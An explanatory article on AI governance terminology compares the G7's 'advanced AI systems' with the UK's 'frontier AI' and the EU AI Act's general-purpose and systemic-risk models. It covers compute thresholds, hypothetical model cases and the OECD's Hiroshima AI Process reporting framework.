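# "Advanced AI systems": the G7's term for the most capable AI, compared with "frontier AI" and "general-purpose AI"

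## What do the G7 documents mean by "advanced AI systems"?

"Advanced AI systems" is the Group of Seven's (G7) term for the most capable artificial intelligence. It comes from two voluntary texts of 30 October 2023, a set of Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct, which set out how organisations should test, secure and report on the systems they build. In the same months, the UK was preparing a summit on "frontier AI" and the EU was negotiating rules for "general-purpose AI", two other official terms for much the same technology.

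The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, and the EU takes part in its meetings. *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a report by the Danish newspaper B.T. on the group's June 2026 summit, describes the G7 as a forum in which countries coordinate their policies and exchange views. The G7 has no formal powers, so its leaders can issue statements and make requests of companies, but they cannot pass laws as the G7.

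A voluntary code therefore binds nobody. In *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, Shrishak (2023) objected on behalf of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) that the principles might not be enough for people harmed by AI, who would have no regulator or court to turn to. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, list several ways such a code can still have effects. Companies may follow it as good corporate practice or because they expect regulation, parties may refer to it in private contracts, and courts may weigh it when deciding who is liable for harm. Legislators can also borrow from it. Japan has already worked the Guiding Principles into its AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024, though those guidelines are voluntary too. In *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct*, Mostyn, Kristensen and colleagues (2023),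 lawyers at the firm Cleary Gottlieb, thought that UK regulators might draw on the G7 material when applying existing rules to AI. All of these uses work better if people can tell which systems the Code covers, which depends on how "advanced AI systems" is defined.

### Models, systems and the two named examples

A model is the trained component of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. A system is the working product built around one or more models, including its interface, its filters and perhaps a connection to a search engine. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, code or other content.

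The last two categories only partly overlap. A hospital supplier might adapt a foundation model to sort medical scans, and the result would not be generative AI. A small program that draws cartoon faces is generative AI, but nobody would call it a foundation model. The G7 texts name both categories side by side. They also name foundation models as examples of advanced AI systems, although a model is a component of a finished system.

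### From Hiroshima to the leaders' statement

In their Hiroshima summit communiqué of May 2023, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year (G7, 2023). They suggested topics including copyright, transparency and disinformation. The mandate, which is reprinted in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023), does not contain the phrase "advanced AI systems".

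Over the summer the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does much of the G7's analytical work on AI, compiled a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI. On 7 September the G7's digital ministers adopted a statement that promised guiding principles and a code of conduct. Its subject was "advanced AI systems" rather than generative AI.

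*広島AIプロセスの検討状況と今後の進め方*, by the Japanese ministry's Global Strategy Bureau (国際戦略局, 2023), dates the basic agreement on the draft principles to 9 October, at an informal G7 meeting during the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. The EU, the US and Japan then each asked for comments. The European Commission gave respondents a week, from 13 October. Japan opened its consultation on 24 October and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, kept it open until 5 November, six days after the leaders published the final text. The bureau still planned to use late comments for a wider policy package in December.

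The G7 leaders published the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct on 30 October, two days before the UK's summit opened. In December, ministers agreed on the wider package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework. *Hiroshima AI Process*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, presents it as the first international framework of its kind.

### From "such as" to "the most advanced"

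In their September statement, the G7 (2023) ministers linked advanced AI systems to foundation models and generative AI in different phrases, none of which defines the limits of the category. They had met to discuss advanced AI systems "with a focus on foundation models and generative AI". Two paragraphs later, they saw new risks in such systems, "in particular" those two kinds. In explaining why a code for developers was urgent, they wrote "such as foundation models and generative AI". "With a focus on" and "in particular" single out the part of the category that matters most at the moment, while "such as" only introduces examples.

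The October draft, the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, used the loosest wording, offering guidance on "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI". Read naturally, this covers all foundation models and all generative AI, including both a leading laboratory's chatbot and a modest image generator that a small studio trained for its own use. Other kinds of system may count too, since the two named are only examples. The Software & Information Industry Association, a US trade body, complained to the US government that the draft left the term undefined, and took the two examples to suggest that the principles covered only those types of system (SIIA 2023).

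The G7's final text, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, instead concerns "the most advanced AI systems", which it describes as "including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". It shortens this to "advanced AI systems" for the rest of the document.

"Most advanced" ranks AI systems against each other, whereas "generative AI" classifies them by what they do. Most systems cannot rank among the most advanced, which excludes the small studio's image generator. The second "most advanced" also matters, because "including foundation models and generative AI systems" would have covered every ordinary chatbot. The word "including" leaves room for other kinds of systems. An exceptionally capable system that is neither a foundation model nor generative, such as one that runs a power grid, could still qualify.

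It is unclear how much the change mattered to the drafters. In their covering statement of the same day, the G7 (2023) leaders went back to "in particular, foundation models and generative AI". The European Commission's press release, *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), kept the draft's "such as", so anyone who read only that would have understood the term to cover the broad class. SIIA had asked for a narrower scope six days earlier, but the published texts give no reason for the new wording, and the timing does not prove that the request led to it. Shortening "the most advanced AI systems" to "advanced AI systems" also weakens the narrowing, because each of the eleven principles, read outside the document, reads just as it would have in the draft.

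Where the English repeats "most advanced", the Japanese version, *高度なAIシステムを開発する組織向けの広島プロセス国際指針*, uses two different terms. It describes the foundation models and generative AI systems as 最先端 (*saisentan*), "cutting-edge" or literally "at the foremost tip", and the AI systems as a whole as 最も高度な (*mottomo kōdo na*), "most advanced" in the sense of the highest level or sophistication. A reader of the Japanese could take the first term to mean a system's position at the front of the field and the second to mean its degree of sophistication. A system can lose that position when a competitor moves ahead, even if its sophistication hasn't changed.

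That distinction was probably unintended. The Japanese text is labelled 仮訳, "provisional translation". The Japanese Code, the G7's *高度なAIシステムを開発する組織向けの広島プロセス国際行動規範*, repeats the same pair of words in its opening. Under its first action, however, it uses a third word, 先進的 (*senshinteki*), where the English has just "advanced". Translators would be unlikely to add a third word if they were trying to preserve a technical distinction.

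### What the definition leaves out

The G7 supplied neither a measure for ranking AI systems nor a cut-off for deciding which ones count as advanced. Its definition sets no threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, although some laws do. It also includes no capability test, such as a score on an agreed benchmark or a demonstrated ability to find security holes in software.

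The phrase "the most advanced" also sets no date for the comparison. A model that led the field in October 2023, but that a dozen others have since overtaken, qualifies if one ranks systems on the day of their release or on the day the leaders published the text, but not if one ranks them today. The choice of date determines whether a company's duties under the Code lapse as its product ages, and the wording doesn't favour any of these readings.

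There is also no body that decides which organisations are covered. The Code mentions organisations that "may endorse" it, but gives no procedure for endorsing it and no list of those expected to do so. Each developer decides for itself whether its model is among the most advanced, and no one is responsible for challenging a developer that concludes its model is not.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa call the definition tentative and think the G7 avoided a rigid one so that the texts could be adapted as the technology changed. Their inference is plausible, since the drafters called both texts living documents and the leaders promised to review and update them as necessary. A compute figure from 2023 might have become outdated within a few years, whereas "the most advanced" still applies as systems improve. However, the phrase doesn't make clear which systems count at any given time. Habuka and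 Socol de la Osa also ask which criteria should identify an advanced AI system, naming compute, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output a model handles. They want the G7 to add a glossary or an agreed method of classification. No revision has followed so far. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group that tracks the process, still lists the 2023 texts as the core documents in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, whose entries run to May 2026 and include no new version.

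Industry groups wanted a clearer boundary from the start. SIIA urged the G7 to copy the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies in July 2023, which applied to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That wording also lacks a measure, but it does provide a point of comparison, the best models already in existence. *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023), which the trade group BSA | The Software Alliance wrote ten days after the final text came out, treats the term as still undefined, even with its superlative, and asks the G7 to confine it to the most capable models that pose a high risk of harm. Both groups speak for software companies, which gain from a narrow scope, and this may have shaped their proposals. Mostyn and colleagues, lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb,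 also wrote that the Code does not conclusively define the term.

A reasonable defence of the vagueness is that, under both texts, organisations should act in a manner "commensurate to the risks". A company with a modest system can take modest steps, so it matters less whether that system counts as "advanced". This helps a company that wants to comply and is deciding how much to do, but it is less help to an outsider judging whether a company that did nothing has fallen short. SIIA also pointed out that governments had not agreed on what a "risk-based approach" is, so the defence relies on another undefined term.

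### Developers, users and "all AI actors"

The titles of both texts refer only to organisations developing advanced AI systems, but the body of the Guiding Principles is broader. Its first sentence offers guidance to organisations "developing and using" these systems. Under the second paragraph, the principles "should apply to all AI actors", when and as applicable, across design, development, deployment and use. A law firm that licenses a leading chatbot for its staff therefore falls outside the titles but within both of these passages.

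The October draft has the same title and the same two sentences, so none of this was a last-minute slip. It goes back to September, when the ministers promised principles for organisations "developing, deploying, and using" advanced AI systems, and on that basis a code of conduct for developers alone. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* follows that plan. Its opening has almost the same definition word for word, but it offers "voluntary guidance" only to organisations developing the systems, and drops the word "using". Those organisations are later asked to apply the code's actions at every stage of a system's life, including use. This is consistent with the opening if developers are expected to monitor their systems after release.

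The trade groups found the mixture unhelpful. SIIA noted that some obligations make sense only for those who develop AI and others only for those who deploy or use it. BSA gave the example of a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans. The bank knows how its staff use the system and whether customers complain, while the company that built it generally does not. BSA therefore wanted deployers to be responsible for the second principle, on watching for misuse after release. That would also have reduced the obligations of BSA's own members, many of which sell AI to businesses like the bank, but the argument about who holds which information doesn't depend on that interest.

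The problem is worse because the drafters blur the line between models and systems. Suppose one company trains a foundation model and another builds a legal research product on top of it. The first company has clearly developed something the definition covers. Whether the second has "developed" an advanced AI system or merely used one depends on whether "system" refers to the model or the product, and the drafters used the word for both. In September they wanted developers to report "models' capabilities", but by October they had changed this to "advanced AI systems' capabilities", and elsewhere the text uses "model/system". Mostyn and colleagues warned rule-makers against conflating foundation models with the systems that integrate them, for similar reasons.

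### The eleven actions

The September list had ten items, and the final texts added an eleventh on data protection and intellectual property. The Code asks organisations to assess and reduce risks before and after release, look for vulnerabilities and misuse once a system is in use, publish what the system can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. It also asks them to adopt and disclose risk management policies, protect their systems against theft and intrusion, make AI-generated content identifiable, and invest in safety research. The last three items are to direct AI at problems in areas such as climate change, health and education, to help write technical standards, and to manage data quality while protecting personal data and intellectual property.

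Several of these actions make sense only for the developer of a large model. Only an organisation that holds the weights can store them in a secure environment and limit which employees can reach them. The testing in the first action includes checks on whether a model lowers the barriers to making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and on whether it can copy itself or train other models. The Code calls for these tests at several points, above all before release, when customers do not yet have the product. Recording datasets and design decisions and countering bias in the training data are also tasks for whoever trained the model. A company that licenses someone else's model can still write a risk policy, train its staff, report misuse and tell people that they are talking to a machine. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, from December 2023,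 acknowledges that some elements can apply only to developers.

The actions the documents call for are in some ways a better guide than the definition to what the drafters had in mind. Securing model weights and testing whether models could help people make weapons suggest a focus on a handful of very large models. Watermarking and checks for harmful bias suggest a wider scope, since a forged photograph from a mediocre image generator can do as much damage as one from a better system. The final wording, however, excludes mediocre generators.

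## How does the phrase differ from "frontier AI" and "general-purpose AI"?

"Frontier AI" means nearly the same as the G7's phrase. It was the subject of the UK's AI Safety Summit, which opened at Bletchley Park two days after the G7 leaders published their texts. "General-purpose AI" comes from the EU's AI Act, a binding law published in July 2024, and is far broader. However, the Act singles out very capable general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and that group is close to what the G7 describes.

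### Frontier AI

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's ...". The government built on definitions that companies and civil society groups already used and was still working to identify where the frontier lay.

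According to the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, the term in 2023 mainly covered large language models such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The paper leaves out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3. All three were powerful, but none could do as wide a variety of tasks.

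The introduction also puts narrow AI, meaning AI designed for a single task or a small set of tasks, within the scope of the summit if it has dangerous capabilities. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) then adds it to the definition of the "frontier", which includes "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Twenty-eight countries and the EU backed this wording, including every member of the G7, so the same governments endorsed two definitions of the most capable AI in one week.

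In the Declaration's sentence, the requirement to match or exceed today's most advanced models comes at the end, after the clause on narrow AI, so it is unclear whether it also applies to narrow tools. If it does, applying it means comparing, for example, a protein-design program with a chatbot, which only makes sense skill by skill. If it doesn't, any narrow tool that could cause harm is at the frontier, however crude it is.

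The UK also focused on fewer risks than the G7. The summit concentrated on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The UK government thought existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with misinformation, bias and the automation of jobs, and it cited the Hiroshima AI Process as one of the efforts to address such harms. The G7's Code of Conduct covers both kinds of harm.

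### General-purpose AI and systemic risk

*Article 3* of the AI Act, reproduced as amended on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping before release. A model doesn't have to match other models to qualify, so one that is two generations out of date can still be general-purpose. *General-purpose AI models*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise explains that people can use these models for various purposes.

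Since "significant generality" is hard to measure, the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a rule of thumb. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on them, a model normally counts if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A model above the threshold can still be excluded if it is too specialised, and some models below it can qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The threshold is low enough to include many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified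 at least 201 models above it, and another 126 that might be.

The Act reserves its heavier duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. This is almost the Bletchley wording. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, describes two ways into the category:

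- The model has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.
- The Commission designates the model because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data and the compute.

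Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. Providers of models classed as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

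The EU amended the Act in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment mostly concerned other parts of the Act, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the rules on general-purpose AI remained in place. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. It can now fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million and restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

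### Breadth and rank

"General-purpose" describes how many things a model can do, while "frontier" and "advanced" describe how capable it is compared with other models. A modest chatbot and the best model in the world are both general-purpose, but only the second is at the frontier. The closest match in EU law to the G7's "advanced AI systems" is therefore the systemic-risk tier, which the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes as the most advanced or most impactful models.

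The G7 definition and the EU tier don't match exactly. The wording "most impactful" allows the Commission to designate a fairly ordinary model with an enormous number of users, although nobody would call it one of the most advanced. The G7 definition can also include a highly capable system with only one purpose, which the EU tier excludes.

| | Advanced AI systems (G7) | Frontier AI (UK summit) | General-purpose AI model (EU) | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) |
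|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model or system** | Systems, with foundation models as an example | Mainly models | Models | Models |
| **Relative or fixed line** | Relative | Relative | Fixed | Relative, with a fixed compute line as a presumption |
| **Test used** | "Most advanced", with no measure | Matches or exceeds today's most advanced models; some harmful narrow AI | Wide range of tasks; 10^23 FLOP as a rule of thumb | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or equivalent impact |
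| **Who decides** | Each developer | No one named | The provider first, then the Commission | The provider notifies; the Commission rules on objections and can designate |
| **Legal effect** | None directly | None directly | Binding duties, with fines | Further binding duties, with fines |

### Four invented cases

The differences are easier to see with examples. The four below are invented, and all of them come onto the market in late 2026.

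**(a) A leading model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP** fits every label. It is one of the most advanced models in the world, so the G7 would call it an advanced AI system and the UK would call it frontier AI. Its training compute is thirty times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its provider could try to rebut that presumption, but would struggle to show that a leading model doesn't match the most advanced ones.

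**(b) An open-weight chatbot model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP.** "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the trained model. It was trained with a sixtieth of the compute used for model (a), so it is probably neither "most advanced" nor at the frontier. In 2023, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* predicted that open-source models would keep improving but remain behind the frontier. In the EU, however, (b) is clearly a general-purpose model, with training compute fifty times the 10^23 FLOP threshold. If its licence is truly free and open-source, the developer can skip the technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Model (b) was trained with half the compute that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission could designate it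 anyway, and the open-source exemptions would then end.

**(c) A narrow biological design tool** that only proposes new proteins isn't a general-purpose model, however much compute went into it. The Commission's guidelines treat models for specialised jobs such as weather modelling as likely to be out of scope, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Other parts of the Act could still apply to a product that uses the tool, because the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

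A protein-design tool might well be "frontier AI" under the Bletchley Declaration if it could help someone design a dangerous toxin, although the UK's discussion paper left AlphaFold out of its scope. Under the G7 definition, the answer depends on whether the tool is among "the most advanced AI systems", and the definition doesn't specify whether to compare it with other protein-design tools or with all AI. The test in the Code's first action, whether a system makes biological weapons easier to develop, would suit the tool very well.

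**(d) A start-up's legal research product built on model (a).** The start-up writes instructions for the model, connects it to a database of court cases and adds a filter for bad answers. In the EU, the start-up counts as the provider of an AI system, and model (a)'s developer as the provider of the model. The start-up would become a model provider only if it modified (a) using more than a third of the original training compute (here, more than 10^26 FLOP), which no ordinary start-up could afford. Even then, its documentation duties would cover only its changes. The UK definition also separates models from the products built on them, since frontier AI consists mainly of models, which can "then enable narrow use cases". The G7 texts leave it unclear whether the start-up has developed an advanced AI system or only used one.

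The uncertainty about (d) partly reflects a wider lack of clarity about the words "model" and "system". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many of those 43 simply described a model as part of a system. Most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, whose later revisions made the boundary between model and system less clear.

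Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system also includes other components, such as an interface for inputs and outputs. By that standard, everything the start-up added belongs to the system. This can matter in court. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material because it found that the components they had built around the model had led the model to generate that material. The G7 could adopt a similar distinction without changing which models count as "most advanced", and doing so would at least settle who is responsible for testing (a) and who for testing (d).

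### When better models arrive

Suppose that by late 2028 a dozen newer models are clearly better than (a). Under the UK definition, whether (a) still counts as frontier AI depends on what "today's" means. If it refers to the day someone applies the definition, (a) no longer counts. If it refers to November 2023, (a) will always count, as will every other model that can do what the best models of 2023 could. The first reading is more natural, because the UK planned to track where the frontier was and where it might move.

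In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the European Commission explained that the EU's tier is for models that are among the most advanced "at that point in time", or that have an equivalent impact, and that the models in it may change. But (a)'s training compute will always be 3×10^26 FLOP, so the presumption will continue to apply unless the Commission raises the compute threshold above that figure. Under Article 52, providers must submit any objections with the original notification. The article gives an explicit right to ask for a reassessment, after six months, only to providers whose models the Commission has designated. Because (a) entered the tier through the compute threshold instead, it could remain there long after its rivals have overtaken it.

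A good reason to keep (a) there is that if it could help someone make a pathogen in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, even if better models have arrived. The best argument for removing it is that people may have prepared for what it can do, for instance by fixing the security holes it could find. The Commission's answers mention such "societal adaptation" as one reason the tier may change.

The G7 text leaves this open because it sets no date for the comparison. The developer of (a) could stop watching for misuse in 2028 while another developer continued for ten years, and both could claim to be following the Code.

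*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, discusses an alternative definition based on what regulators know. It would cover models whose capabilities and risks are still poorly understood, and a model would leave the category once regulators had become familiar with it. US chemicals law works somewhat like this, with separate rules for any substance that is not on an official list of known ones. Model (a) could then leave the category regardless of its rivals. But someone would have to decide when a model is well enough understood, and developers often discover new capabilities after release.

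### The case against fixed compute lines

Compute stands in for capability, which stands in for risk. The paper from the Institute for Law & AI warns that definitions with several such layers easily drift from their purpose. A compute threshold can drift in two opposite directions.

First, the threshold becomes too high to catch dangerous models. The UK government's discussion paper cited research suggesting that each year, better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance. If that rate held from 2023 to 2026, the compute needed would have fallen to an eighth. Model (b), trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, would then perform like a 2023 model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP. Model (b) would fall below the EU's threshold even though it performed like a 2023 model trained with four times the threshold's compute.

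Second, the 10^25 FLOP threshold becomes too low to pick out the most capable models, because developers keep using more compute for training. In late 2024 the most capable models had used up to about 5×10^25 FLOP, by the Institute's figures, and the Commission could still describe systemic-risk models as the work of a handful of companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026), too many for all of them to be "the most advanced" in any ordinary sense.

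These problems call for opposite remedies. Raising the threshold would again limit the tier to a few leading models, but it would miss more models like (b). Lowering it would do the reverse. The right choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover the best models or all models above some level of danger. The phrase "match or exceed the most advanced" suggests the former.

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher well known for warning about the technology's risks, was among the experts who supported revising it. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In October 2025, the Commission's research centre published six studies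 on topics including compute thresholds, according to *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (MLex, 2025). But the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, and the threshold in the law was still 10^25 at the end of July 2026.

The US government has been too slow to update a computing threshold before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the government had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were, in the Institute's words, "ineffective at best".

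The main defence of a fixed compute threshold is that it is predictable. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, and so know early whether the rules will apply, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards. Nobody can reliably measure capabilities before the model exists, and even afterwards it is difficult, because good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously hard to design. Measuring risk directly is harder still. The developer of (b) can tell whether its model falls under the 10^25 presumption, but under the G7 wording it has to guess how its model will compare with models that other developers have not yet released.

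Legislators can also combine the two approaches. An early version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. Because the performance standard was fixed, it would have covered efficient models that met it with less compute. The final version replaced the performance test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, which made the category narrower. The EU also combines the approaches, using a rebuttable presumption and a power to designate models. This seems better than a numerical threshold alone, provided that the Commission updates the threshold.

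US lawmakers have mostly settled on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it as a provisional reporting threshold, and set one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold could have covered tool (c). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP to define a "frontier model". Model (a) is above both the Californian and European thresholds, but a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU and would not be a frontier model in California.

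## Who counts as a developer of advanced AI systems in practice?

In practice, an organisation counts as a developer of advanced AI systems if it chooses to report as one. The OECD publishes reports in which organisations explain how they follow the Code of Conduct. It has rules about where these organisations are based, but it doesn't check whether their systems are among the most advanced. The organisations that have reported range from OpenAI and Anthropic to a preparatory school in South Korea.

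### The principles for all AI actors

The G7 already meant its October principles to apply beyond developers. In December 2023 its ministers agreed on a separate version for "all AI actors", which repeats the eleven principles, to be applied "when and as relevant and appropriate", and adds a twelfth on promoting trustworthy and responsible use. Schools as well as laboratories can follow the twelfth principle, under which organisations should improve their own and, where appropriate, other people's understanding of AI, including how advanced systems can worsen problems such as disinformation.

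The December text still concerns "advanced AI systems" and relies on the October principles for the term's meaning. Read strictly, it covers a school whose teachers use a leading chatbot but not a company that trains a small model to sort its own invoices, even though the company does more AI development.

### How the reporting framework works

The 2023 texts gave organisations no standard way to show that they were following the Code. In March 2024 the G7's ministers asked the OECD for a way to monitor it, and that summer the OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations. The G7 agreed on the final version in December, according to *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, a 2025 presentation by two Japanese officials, Teramura and Iida. The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025.

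The OECD's rules for the first version required an organisation to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The rules had no requirements about what the organisation had built.

Each organisation then answered 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
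- reporting publicly on what its systems can and cannot do
- governance and handling incidents
- helping people recognise AI-generated content
- research on safety and on risks to society
- using AI for wider human benefit.

Almost any company could answer some of these questions, such as "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" Others, such as how the organisation limits access to unreleased model weights, make sense mainly for organisations that train models.

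The OECD publishes the reports in full, under the organisations' names. For the first version, its staff checked that each organisation was in an eligible country, that it had answered every question and that its links worked, but they did not assess whether the answers were true. Organisations that reported and committed to the Code could appear under a "HAIP Brand" (Hiroshima AI Process), which the OECD said was neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD could remove an organisation for missing an annual report, giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but not for lacking advanced systems.

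### A term that nobody has narrowed

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the main web page for the current version, describes the scheme as open to "developers, deployers, and providers of advanced AI systems" but gives no definition or threshold for such systems. However, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD defines them for this purpose as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is essentially the OECD's general definition of an AI system, and it would include a spam filter. If the OECD applies it, the word "advanced" does not limit who can report.

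The Japanese government has used the term in its own guidance without making it more precise. The March 2026 version of its AI Guidelines for Business quotes the G7 definition, including the two different Japanese expressions for "most advanced". The guidelines are much more specific about roles. They distinguish between AI developers, AI providers (who build AI into services) and AI business users, and explain that one company can be all three. They also reproduce all twelve principles for AI actors. The heading of that section used to refer to businesses involved with advanced AI systems, but the March revision replaced it with the title of the G7's principles for all AI actors. Ten further principles in the guidelines apply to every business that uses AI, so a company that wrongly decides its system isn't "advanced" would still have those to follow.

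In June 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a guide for organisations that want to join the G7 reporting framework. Its glossary has 26 entries, including "edge case", "red-teaming" and "systemic risk", for which it cites the EU's AI Act. The glossary has no entry for "advanced AI systems", although the phrase appears in several of the questions the guide explains.

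### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. According to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, they came from:

- **large US technology companies and AI laboratories:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce
- **telecoms companies:** KDDI, NTT and SoftBank from Japan, and TELUS from Canada
- **other Japanese companies:** Fujitsu, NEC, Preferred Networks and Rakuten
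- **smaller or less familiar organisations:** AI21 Labs, Data Privacy and AI, KYP.ai, MGOIT, Fayston Preparatory School, and West Lake, a research and education service.

Six more, including Amazon, followed that year, bringing the total for the first version to 25. Bogen and colleagues examined 24 of these reports. Eighteen came from organisations with at least 250 employees and three from organisations with fewer than ten. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. Data Privacy and AI, a consultancy, described the advice it gives clients. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. Yet the title of the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), uses "developers" for the whole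 group.

By 2 October 2026, the OECD had published 31 reports under version 2.0, and it added four more in November. The rise from 19 to 31 overstates the growth, because the first version had reached 25 reports by the end of 2025. One unnamed American entry is probably Google's. If so, 16 of the 31 organisations had also reported in 2025, 15 were new, and nine of the earlier reporters, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not yet reported under version 2.0.

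The newcomers included the Canadian AI developer Cohere, but most were companies that few people would associate with the most advanced AI, such as the Paris metro operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and the advertising company Criteo. No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine of the 31 were French in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0.

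Several leading developers are missing from the list. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have not reported under either version. France's Mistral AI was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had reported by the end of November, and Mistral was not one of them. No Chinese laboratory appears on the list, and one based in China could not have qualified, because China is not in any of the three groups of eligible countries. The list therefore omits some organisations that fit the phrase "most advanced" and includes many that don't.

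### Version 2.0 and the search for more reporters

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, which makes reporting quicker for small companies and the number of organisations following a given practice easier to count. It also takes account of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

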